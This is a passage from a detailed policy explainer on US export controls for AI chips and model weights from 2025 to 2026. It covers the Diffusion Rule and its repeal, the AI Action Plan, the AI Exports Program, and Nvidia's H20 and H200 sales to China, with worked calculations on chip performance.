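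Officials would also look at where the buyer's ultimate parent company was headquartered, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany counted as Chinese. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in places where the seller needed no licence.

### The limit for the middle group

For each country in the middle group, BIS set a total of 790,000,000 TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so

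790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips.

*BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, gives the same figure. Officials would presume approval of export applications until a country reached its limit, and refuse them after that. A government could double its limit by giving the US government satisfactory assurances that it would protect the chips. Because the limit counted computing power, a country that bought chips twice as powerful as the H100 would reach it after 25,000.

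*The Parting Blow*, a commentary by another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, noted that the allocation was the same for every country. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same limit as Iceland, with fewer than 400,000. A uniform limit makes sense for stopping anyone from assembling a cluster large enough to train a leading model, since that depends on the number of chips in one place. It makes much less sense for inference, because India would need far more chips than Iceland.

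BIS counted only licensed chips towards the national limit, however, and a customer could also buy up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The seller had to ship directly to the customer, not through a distributor, and obtain a certificate that the customer was still within its allowance. IFP criticised this exemption in March 2025. The 60 shell companies in its example could together have bought twice as many chips as the national limit allowed. The certificates would have left a paper trail, but a smuggler willing to set up that many companies would presumably have been willing to sign them.

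Larger buyers could apply to become approved data-centre operators. A company based in the trusted group could seek a single approval to build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It had to keep at least 75% of its total AI computing power inside the trusted group, and could put no more than 7% of the total in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

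A company based in the middle group could apply for approval country by country. Its allowance rose from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these limits roughly 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need. Several companies could hold approvals in the same country, and their chips did not count towards the national limit.

| Allowance in the middle group | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
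|---|---:|---:|
| Small orders, per customer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National limit, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National limit with government assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| Approved local company, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved local company, last quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| Approved local company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

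By 2027 one approved company could have owned more than six times as much computing power as the basic national limit of 50,000 chips. The rule was therefore looser than that limit alone suggests, but much would have depended on Washington's approval. American officials would have examined each applicant's security and its business ties with the governments and militaries of embargoed countries.

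### Closed weights and open weights

The control on weights covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sending such weights outside the trusted group would require a licence, which BIS would presumptively deny. An exception let companies from the trusted group store weights in most other countries if they met security conditions. BIS also claimed authority over the weights of models that foreign developers trained abroad on controlled chips. It put no new limits on selling access to a model over the internet, because the customer never receives the weights.

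The training threshold was high, but a country could have reached it within the national limit. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a cluster of 50,000 achieved 40% of its theoretical speed, which is an assumption for illustration, it would perform

50,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

It would then take about 5 million seconds, or 58 days, to reach 10²⁶. BIS was counting on the leading developers to build clusters many times larger by the end of the decade.

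Published weights needed no licence, however much compute had been used to train them. BIS relied on the 2024 NTIA report and said that open models benefit groups such as small companies that make translation software and independent AI safety researchers. BIS knew of no open-weight model that had used more than 10²⁶ operations. The exemption also covered developers who fine-tuned a published model and kept the result private, provided that the extra training used no more than 25% of the original compute or 2 × 10²⁵ operations, whichever was higher.

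BIS exempted any closed model less capable than the best open model from the rule's controls, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal it. Each time Meta or DeepSeek published a stronger model, more closed models could therefore become exempt. The rule also let a developer publish its best model without a licence, yet required one to send the same weights privately to a Brazilian company.

This arrangement was defensible as long as open models lagged behind closed ones, as BIS believed they did. BIS wrote that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks "for now", and that it was not "today" imposing controls on them. It gave two reasons for controlling closed weights: someone who holds them can more easily remove a model's safeguards, and nobody can easily stop a stolen copy from spreading. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to published weights. If open models had caught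 up, BIS would have had to either explain why closed ones still needed a licence or extend the control to open ones. The law would have let it extend the control without consulting the public first.

Supporters of open models therefore had reason to see the control on closed weights as a precedent. Meta and the AI Alliance were clearly worried about export controls on open models when they wrote to the White House in March 2025. But the rule's best-known opponents mostly objected to its limits on chips and data centres.

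The chip limits could also have held back open models from abroad. The Falcon model that Thierer cited in the 2024 consultation came from Abu Dhabi, which was in the middle group. A developer there would have needed American approval to build a large cluster. Mistral would have had an easier time because France was in the trusted group. Supporters of openness who welcome good open models from any country therefore had a reason to oppose the chip limits, even though BIS had exempted open models themselves.

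### The opposition

On January 13, the day BIS released the rule, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, called it "unprecedented and misguided" and a "regulatory morass". He complained that it covered technology already found in gaming computers. Some gaming chips are powerful enough to fall under the controls, but sellers needed no licence to ship chips not meant for data centres to buyers almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. The rule would, however, have limited how many data-centre chips Nvidia could sell across most of the world.

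Oracle rents out computing power from data centres in many countries, so the 50% and 7% shares would have affected it directly. Its executive vice president, Ken Glueck, predicted before publication that the rule would be remembered as "one of the most destructive" ever to hit the American technology industry. John Neuffer, who heads the Semiconductor Industry Association, objected that the government was rushing the change out days before a presidential transition, without meaningful input from industry. BIS did, however, delay compliance for 120 days and invite comments in the meantime.

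Microsoft's complaint was narrower. Its president, Brad Smith, wanted to remove the numerical limits but keep the security standards for data centres. He argued in February that the middle group included many countries friendly to the United States, which would turn to China if they could not count on American supply. Microsoft could probably have won approval under the rule and gained an advantage over smaller rivals, so its opposition is harder to dismiss as a wish to avoid regulation altogether. But it also wanted to build abroad without country caps.

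The European Commission complained about the treatment of the EU members outside the trusted group. Two of its commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a similar case in Riyadh in May. He said that the policy of keeping advanced chips from hostile countries was never meant to apply to friends and partners. He also played down the danger of smuggling, saying that AI servers are so large and heavy that an inspector can visit a data centre and count them. However, BIS had very few inspectors abroad to do this.

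Libertarian writers objected in principle to the US government allocating chips among countries. Erwin's complaint about "central planners" fits this rule better than any other chip control, since BIS had set quarterly allowances for approved companies through the end of 2026. The R Street Institute and the Alliance for the Future also wanted narrower export rules.

Many of these objections don't apply to limits on China. Microsoft, the European Commission and Sacks could all accept a strict ban on sales to Chinese companies and still argue that Poland or Saudi Arabia should be free to buy the chips it wanted. Nvidia and Erwin also wanted to sell to China. An opponent who says the rule was wrong about Poland has to show that few chips would leak from there to China or that a lighter measure would stop the leaks, while an opponent of the controls on China has to argue that it is acceptable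 for China to have the chips.

Both groups of opponents warned that buyers denied American chips would buy from Huawei instead. Huawei had few good chips to export in early 2025, so the warning was more plausible for later years. The rule set limits through 2027, and a country planning a national data-centre programme would want to know whose chips it could get after that.

### The defence, and hawks who wanted a different rule

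BIS had a serious argument about diversion. A ban on sales to China does little if a Chinese company can buy the same chips through Malaysia, and officials cannot spot unusual purchases in countries where nobody has to report them. A worldwide licence requirement would have shown the government who was buying chips and where the chips were going. BIS expected the rule to add only 800 filings, but that estimate does not include how long companies would have waited for a decision or how many deals they would have abandoned.

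The second argument was about where the world's largest data centres should be. According to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, the rule was designed to keep most of them in the United States and allied countries. Cheap energy and government money were drawing developers abroad, and a foreign government that hosts a data centre can seize it or demand access. The rule addressed this by requiring American companies to keep half their computing power at home. Evidence that smuggling is rare does not rebut this argument, because the requirement would have been useful even if no chip ever reached China.

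Steptoe, a law firm, noted that several prominent American technology companies attacked the rule but other AI companies publicly supported it. Anthropic, one of the supporters, asked BIS in April 2025 to keep the framework but lower the limit on small orders, spend more on enforcement and let middle-group countries with secure data centres have more chips.

Several supporters of chip controls thought the rule needed changes. Ball had warned that overly broad controls might drive countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates towards Chinese hardware, and the rule placed both in its middle group. IFP and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wanted location checks on chips, whereas the Diffusion Rule relied on certificates and national totals. The checks were meant to stop diversion without capping how many chips a friendly country could buy.

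### The withdrawal of May 2025

The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025, that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply. AP's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported that the announcement followed a week of promises to alter the policy. President Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, which the rule had placed in its middle group of countries.

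The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave reasons similar to those of the industry and allied governments. It said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and insulted dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, ordered enforcement officials not to apply it. He promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. BIS said it would publish a formal repeal and later a replacement, which it called "a much simpler rule", as quoted by Jenner & Block.

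On the same day, BIS published three pieces of guidance that made the announcement much less of a victory for chip-trade supporters than its title suggests. One concerned three Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) explains that BIS would presume these chips had been made in breach of American export controls, because their design or manufacture probably relied on American technology. Anyone, anywhere, who bought, used or sold them without permission could therefore be breaking American law, although buying a chip solely to test it was allowed.

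TechRound gave a stronger version of the warning, in which anyone who used Ascend processors anywhere in the world was in breach. BIS updated its press release on May 16, and the published version refers only to alerting industry to "the risks" of using Chinese chips. The practical message was similar. Supporters of the chip trade had argued that countries denied Nvidia's products would buy Huawei's, and BIS was now trying to make those purchases riskier.

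Another document warned that a seller might need a licence if it knew that a customer would use American chips to train an AI model for a company based in China, and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same applied to an existing data centre that switched to such training, and to Americans who supported it. Steptoe points out that "knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a company could not protect itself by declining to ask. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial models, so a Chinese company could still rent American chips in Malaysia to train a chatbot.

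As Akin Gump and Steptoe describe it, this guidance concerned work for Chinese companies with military or weapons uses, so it posed little risk to ordinary users of Chinese open models. BIS's press release described it more broadly, as a warning about the use of American chips for "training and inference of Chinese AI models". Taken literally, that wording would cover an American hospital that downloaded R1 and ran it on Nvidia chips.

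The last document listed warning signs of smuggling and the checks sellers should make on new customers and data centres. Steptoe concluded that the government had changed its strategy but was not broadly retreating from chip controls. The older restrictions on China remained in force.

### A promised replacement and a rule still on the books

BIS did not issue a replacement for the rule in 2025. It said it would repeal parts of the rule and write a "more streamlined framework", according to the official agenda entry quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). It sent a draft to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13. According to 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, which relies on Reuters, the proposal would have required foreign companies to make investments, and an official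 described it as only an early draft.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule. GAO replied on May 12 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It found that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the rule, so the rule remained legally in effect. GAO also decided that the order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule counted as a rule, because it suspended licensing requirements for everyone. Commerce should therefore have submitted the order to Congress, which could have voted to overturn it.

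Commerce had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion. An agency does have to choose which cases to pursue, but a blanket promise to pursue none of them hardly seems like that kind of choice. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the Diffusion Rule, because the government has five years to bring a case and a later administration might not honour the promise.

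### How Chinese subsidiaries may have been able to buy Blackwell chips

The withdrawal also appears to have reopened a way for Chinese companies to get advanced chips through subsidiaries abroad. In October 2023 BIS had required a licence for sales of these chips to any company whose ultimate parent was based in China or another embargoed country, even if the buyer was elsewhere. The Diffusion Rule replaced the paragraph that set out the licence requirements and, for the most powerful chips, required a licence for every buyer in the world. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore still needed a licence, but only under this worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing it, apparently no separate requirement remained for Chinese subsidiaries outside China. If so, Nvidia could have sold them servers with Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, without a licence.

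On May 31, 2026, BIS declared that sellers did need a licence to supply Nvidia's Blackwell chips and AMD's comparable MI350X to any buyer with an ultimate parent in China, wherever the subsidiary was, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Tech Times describes a possible enforcement gap of 18 months. That estimate is too long, because just over a year had passed since the withdrawal and less than 17 months since BIS published the Diffusion Rule.

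Trump administration officials disputed that there had been any gap, and some evidence supported them. When BIS relaxed the review of H200 sales to China in January 2026, it wrote that it "maintains" a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies located elsewhere, so officials evidently thought such sales still needed permission. But a presumption of denial matters only once a seller has applied, and it had become doubtful whether sellers had to apply.

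GAO's decision helps to explain how both sides could be partly right. The worldwide licence requirement remained in law, so a Chinese subsidiary needed a licence throughout. But BIS had publicly told its officials not to enforce the rule that contained this requirement, so a seller could reasonably have thought the sale was safe.

For supporters of chip controls, this was a reason to write the replacement before abandoning the rule. It also weakens the argument that the government can simply free sales to friendly countries and keep the ban on China. BIS had written both restrictions into the same paragraph, and the attempt to drop the one on friendly countries put the China ban in doubt.

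### The formal repeal of November 2026

BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, 18 months after promising to. The repeal removed the national limits and the trusted group. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept an exception for companies that make or store chips and the government's worldwide claim of authority over foreign-made chips that rely on American technology.

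BIS added new controls in the same document. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or another embargoed country, or owned by one. This covers Chinese customers that rent the chips remotely. Data centres already serving such customers had 90 days to obtain a licence. The new rule went well beyond the subsidiary gap, which had concerned companies that bought chips for themselves, and the May 2025 guidance, which had dealt only with weapons and military intelligence.

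The agency also restored the licence requirements for the countries covered before the Diffusion Rule, and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. All five had been in the middle group. They no longer faced a numerical limit, but their own companies again needed American licences, while American-owned buyers there did not. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article for investors (Gayed, 2026), calls this a carve-out for the big American cloud companies. The Diffusion Rule had also favoured American operators, but it required them to keep half their computing power in the United States.

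The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) reported the approval of the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, who said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale" to China. Openness supporters also gained something from the repeal. BIS deleted the export category for model weights, which it had created in January 2025 and never enforced, along with the provision that had left published weights free of controls only "for now".

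## July 2025: one White House plan for open models, chip exports and chip controls

On July 23, 2025, ten weeks after the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, the White House published its AI Action Plan. IFP, the Foundation for American Innovation, Meta and others had submitted proposals that spring in the consultation that preceded it. The plan only makes recommendations to federal agencies, so it changed no export rule by itself. It recommended support for open models, more chip exports and stricter enforcement of chip controls, according to the archived text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

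### Support for open models

The White House said open-weight models benefit start-ups and organisations with sensitive data, and that academics often need the weights for their experiments. It also made a strategic argument that the United States should have leading open models "founded on American values", because open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research. Meta had made much the same argument to NTIA in 2024.

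The plan left the decision to publish weights "fundamentally up to the developer" and asked the government to create a supportive environment for open models. Most of the proposed support concerned compute. Large cloud companies often require long contracts that start-ups and academics can't afford, so officials were to encourage a market in computing time like the spot and forward markets for commodities. They were also to expand the National AI Research Resource, a public pilot programme giving researchers compute, models and data. NTIA was to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models.

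The White House did not rule out restricting weights. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of comments on the plan by researchers at the think tank CNAS, Withers wrote that the plan arguably left room for NTIA's view that restrictions might one day be justified.

### Selling to allies and refusing adversaries

On exports, the White House began with the chip-trade argument. It wanted to sell the full AI "stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". It said that failing to meet these countries' demand would be an "unforced error" because they would turn to America's rivals. Microsoft had said the same about the countries in the Diffusion Rule's middle group.

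The White House then argued for chip controls on the grounds that advanced compute was essential to both the economy and new military capabilities, so denying it to adversaries was a matter of national security. It asked officials to "explore" using location checks to make sure chips were not in countries of concern. IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation had both asked for location checks in March, but exploring them is a much weaker step than requiring them. The Commerce Department would also work with intelligence officials to find out where smugglers were diverting chips, and would monitor more buyers in high-risk countries, especially where BIS had no officer.

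The plan also recommended new export controls on subsystems of the machines that make chips. The United States and its allies already controlled exports of the main machines but left many of their subsystems uncontrolled, which could help China build its own machines. The White House wanted allies to adopt American controls and not "backfill", which means selling China what American companies cannot. If allies refused, it proposed using tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, through which Washington claims authority over some foreign goods made with American technology.

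These aims fit together as long as each buyer is clearly an ally or an adversary. Selling to Poland takes a customer from Huawei, and refusing to sell to a Chinese company keeps chips from a rival. Sales to allies can also replace some of the revenue that Nvidia loses in China. The Diffusion Rule had capped Poland's purchases partly because chips might reach China from there. The White House now proposed to monitor the chips instead, as IFP and the House Select Committee had recommended.

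### What an export package contains

President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on the same day. The order, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), told the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program within 90 days. Companies apply as a consortium, and each consortium has to offer a package with five layers:

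- hardware and related services, such as chips, servers, networking and cloud computing;
- systems for preparing and labelling data;
- AI models;
- security measures;
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or farming.

The order also required applicants to name target countries, explain who would build, own and run the data centres, and comply with export controls.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) set more detailed terms. A consortium's lead company must be American and cannot have a foreign parent. Officials presume that hardware meets the American-content requirement if at least 51% of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States, but they can accept less. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had asked the government in its *AI Exports Program Comments* (2025) to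 limit domestic-content requirements, if it used them at all. The Chamber wanted trusted foreign companies to take part and supported keeping American AI from adversaries.

A model's owner must usually be at least 51% American. An open-weight model can also qualify if an American company provides the deployment, fine-tuning, security and support, so a package could include a model from France's Mistral. However, Commerce will not accept a package with an open-weight model from a developer based in or controlled by a country of concern, a legal category that includes China. The hardware terms are looser. Suppliers from those countries cannot be members or subcontractors, but an applicant may use their products if it discloses them.

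A supporter of open models could accept the ban on Chinese models because it restricts only what the US government promotes, not what anyone may publish or use. The ban also has limited practical effect, since a buyer with its own data centre can download DeepSeek's weights once the American equipment arrives.

The Diffusion Rule would have capped sales to each country in its middle group, but the exports programme has no cap, and companies can still sell outside it under the ordinary rules. Consortia that Commerce selects may receive introductions to foreign governments, referrals for federal loans and insurance, and priority review of their licence applications. They still need licences for controlled chips, and selection does not guarantee that BIS will grant them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *FAQs* add that the department may refuse a consortium if people associated with a member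 are under criminal investigation over export controls.

Libertarians have less reason to object to this than to a national cap, but they could still complain that officials choose which companies to help. Priority review, one of the main benefits, is valuable only because the government makes exporters wait for licences.

### What the programme has produced

The International Trade Administration (2025), the Commerce agency that promotes exports, asked for public comments in October 2025. It accepted applications from April 1 to June 30, 2026, and received 78 (*Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). That was three times as many as officials had expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), an IANS news report. Officials also worried that they had too few staff for the work.

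Commerce had intended to decide on each application within about 80 days, so even the last applicants with complete paperwork should have had an answer by late September. It named the first 33 consortia on November 16 (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). By then an executive order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI) in official language, and Commerce had renamed the programme to match. On November 30 Commerce opened a second phase for companies that want support for a single deal and do not offer all five layers.

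Salesforce, a business software company, leads one of the 33 consortia. Its package runs on Salesforce's cloud system and combines AI agents with models from Salesforce and other companies. Cloud services count as part of the hardware layer, so a package does not have to involve shipping many chips to the buyer's country. The number of consortia is therefore a poor measure of how many chips the programme will send abroad.

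Other agencies have started related schemes. Pillsbury notes that the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, launched an initiative called ExportAI in May 2026. In August the State Department began a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

The largest known sums come from a November deal with Qatar's government, described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars. The Diffusion Rule had put Qatar in its middle group, with a basic limit equal to 50,000 H100s. At $15,000 each, the highest American price that Erwin cited, those chips would have cost $750 million. Approved data-centre operators could have bought more under the old rule,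 but the new deal is still on a much larger scale.

It is harder to show that the programme caused any sales. In June 2026 Winter-Levy and Tawil, in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to use it as a tool of economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, for example, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Commerce's earlier call for proposals partly addressed this problem by giving more weight to markets where American support could decide whether a buyer chose American or Chinese technology, but officials could still select packages for any other market.

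### Where the aims conflict

The White House justified exports to allies by arguing that a country without American chips would buy a rival's. The same is true of a Chinese company, which can buy from Huawei. Chip-trade supporters can therefore see a sale to China as spreading American technology, while chip-control supporters see it as arming a rival. The plan does not settle this disagreement because it does not specify how powerful a chip has to be to count as the "advanced" compute that adversaries must not have.

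The administration had reversed its restriction on the H20 earlier that month. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, although the records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)). Supporters of the chip trade could cite the plan's passage on exports to defend those licences, while hawks could cite its passage on enforcement to attack them.

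Remote access causes a similar conflict in allied countries. Suppose an American company sells 50,000 chips to a data centre in Malaysia, which rents them to a Chinese developer. The sale would expand the use of American hardware, and a location check would confirm that every chip was in Malaysia, but the Chinese developer would be using them. The plan did not cover remote access, although the Foundation for American Innovation had asked for limits on it in March.

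Support for open weights is also hard to reconcile with the plan's goal of stopping adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". As Withers had objected in 2024, a Chinese laboratory can download an American open model for free. NTIA had weighed that risk against the benefits of worldwide adoption, but the White House did not do so in its plan.

### How the camps received the plan

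The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) welcomed nearly all of the plan. In *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025), FAI praised the support for open models, which resembled its own "open source diplomacy", and the export packages, which its staff had also proposed. FAI wanted the United States to capture markets worldwide while limiting the Chinese Communist Party's access to the most advanced American technology, so it also supported the chip controls and welcomed the recommendation for location checks. But FAI exaggerated the break with the previous administration when it credited the plan with reversing Biden's "hostility" to open models. Biden's NTIA had recommended against restricting open weights, and the Diffusion Rule had exempted them.

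The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, was closer to the chip-trade camp. In *AI Leadership Isn’t Won by Hiding the Ball*, it welcomed the plan's encouragement of openness and thought earlier restrictions had often been too tight. It argued that DeepSeek had shown how developers could build on other countries' models, which undermined the purpose of chip controls. But it accepted location checks and closing loopholes as targeted enforcement. It presented the plan mainly as a move away from restriction, which underplays the plan's statement that America "must impose strong export controls".

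The administration has since carried out much of the plan without Congress, although the forum had also warned that it would remain "largely aspirational" unless Congress acted. But a later president could drop the exports programme or rewrite the chip rules, just as Trump dropped the Diffusion Rule.

CNAS published individual comments from several researchers rather than a single position. Withers wrote that Chinese open-weight models were ahead of American ones in capability and use, and that correcting this should be the strategic priority. In 2024 he had suggested discouraging the release of the most advanced American models, so China's progress seems to have changed how he weighs the risks and benefits of release. He also thought that smuggling was a growing problem and that location checks deserved more attention.

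His colleagues broadly supported the export packages. Vivek Chilukuri compared them to the bundles of equipment, finance and support that Huawei had used to win mobile network contracts. But he saw a tension between declaring a goal of American "dominance" and asking allies to depend on American technology. Janet Egan thought that complete packages would give countries less reason to build their own AI systems from scratch.

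The CNAS researchers were more cautious about controls than the White House. Ruby Scanlon supported restricting subsystems for chipmaking machines, but only after a study of which ones mattered and in coordination with the other countries that make them. Otherwise, foreign suppliers would take the business, and American companies would have less to spend on research. Emily Kilcrease preferred offering allies benefits such as faster licensing, because controls on companies in other countries are the hardest to enforce. Geoff Gertz noted that the H20 reversal had left allies unsure what American policy was, which would make it harder to persuade them to copy it.

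### The chip recommendations by late 2026

By late 2026 the exports programme was operating, and BIS had acted on the diversion of chips. BIS announced its rule on remote access on November 16, the same day that Commerce named the 33 consortia (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Commerce was promoting AI exports while BIS, one of its own bureaus, made some of them harder.

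The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under American export rules. The White House had recommended similar pressure on other governments. The limits on remote access went further than the White House plan, although BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts for users of shopping sites and social media.

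Location checks had made less progress. In its summary of the November rule, BIS relied on sellers and data centres to investigate their customers and did not mention checks on the chips themselves. A separate bill, the Chip Security Act, would make such checks compulsory. The proposed controls on subsystems were apparently also still outstanding. The November rule tightened the conditions for factories and packaging companies that export advanced chips, which affects who can have chips made abroad but does not limit which machine parts a Chinese toolmaker can buy.

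## April 2025 to spring 2026: Nvidia's sales to China

The AI Action Plan left open which chips the United States should refuse to sell to China. The Trump administration decided this one chip at a time. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but nine months later it was prepared to license the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing power. Officials who favoured the sales argued that selling the chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. China's government then kept most of the chips out of the country.

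### The H20: a ban, a reversal and a payment

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The chip's fast connections had raised concerns that Chinese buyers could link many H20s into a supercomputer. Nvidia's shares fell 6% after it announced the licence requirement on April 15, according to Nellis and Freifeld in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The Commerce Department also restricted the MI308, a similar chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD.

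Nvidia had made the H20 mainly for China and had few other buyers for it. The company first expected a $5.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, but Nvidia (2025) reported in May that the charge was $4.5 billion. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the license requirement took effect, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. Its total revenue for the quarter was still 69% higher than a year earlier because customers elsewhere bought so many of its other chips. It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the next quarter.

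The administration reversed itself in mid-July, and Nvidia and AMD prepared to resume sales. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said on CNBC that the United States should not sell China its best chips. But he called the H20 a "deprecated" (outdated) chip and said it was important to take market share from Huawei (Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said around the same time that the idea was to sell China enough to get its developers addicted to American technology.

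In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling H20 and MI308 chips in China. The legal basis was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. The payment also had little to do with security, since it would not reduce any danger the chips posed in Chinese hands. Libertarians who welcomed the sales had a reason to dislike the payment, and hawks could complain that the government now earned money from exports it was supposed to police.

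Few sales followed. On July 31 China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2025 that H20 sales had totaled about $50 million in the latest quarter.

### Why a slow chip can run models well

Sacks's description of the H20 was fair in terms of arithmetic but misleading in terms of memory. The table compares Nvidia's published specifications for the H20, the H200 and the B200, a Blackwell chip. The last column is calculated for a hypothetical model with 70 billion one-byte weights.

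| Chip | Year announced | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Tokens a second for one user |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| H20 | 2023 | 2,370 | 4.0 | 57 |
| H200 | 2023 | 15,800 | 4.8 | 69 |
| B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 8.0 | 114 |

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory and perform about two operations with each of them, a multiplication and an addition. In this example that means reading 70 gigabytes and performing 140 billion operations. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so its memory allows

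4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens a second.

The H20 can also perform about 296 trillion operations a second, enough for more than 2,000 tokens. Its arithmetic units are therefore idle about 97% of the time, waiting for data. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP but answers this user only 20% faster, because its memory is only 20% faster.

The same calculation explains why IFP had put the H20 about 20% ahead of the H100 at inference. The H20's memory bandwidth is 4.0 terabytes a second and the H100's is 3.35, a ratio of 1.19.

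A company that serves many users can get more out of each chip by handling their requests together, since the chip then produces a token for every user each time it reads the weights. With enough users, the limit becomes the chip's arithmetic speed rather than its memory speed. In the example, the H20 reaches that point at about 37 users and the H200 at about 200, so a busy service would get much more out of an H200. But the chip also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation, which grows with the length of the text. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 write long answers, which makes fast memory more important again.

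Training processes huge numbers of tokens at once, so it depends much more on fast arithmetic than running a model does, and the H20's arithmetic is slow. Officials who worried mainly about China training better models could therefore reasonably have allowed the H20, but those who worried about China running existing models for millions of people had good reason to block it, especially when anyone could download those models for free.

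### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD the comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Trump had recently held a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months for looser rules.

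The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule on January 15. Officials would now review applications to sell a chip to China case by case if its total processing performance (TPP) was below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and the MI325X fit within these limits. The B200 exceeds both, so applications to sell it would still face a presumption of denial.

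The bandwidth limit corrected a weakness in the older rules, which did not cover memory. But it was more than three times the 2 terabytes a second that IFP had proposed, and high enough to allow every chip Nvidia had designed for China.

The chip also had to be on sale in the United States already, and the exporter had to certify that:

- the sale would not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity needed for their chips;
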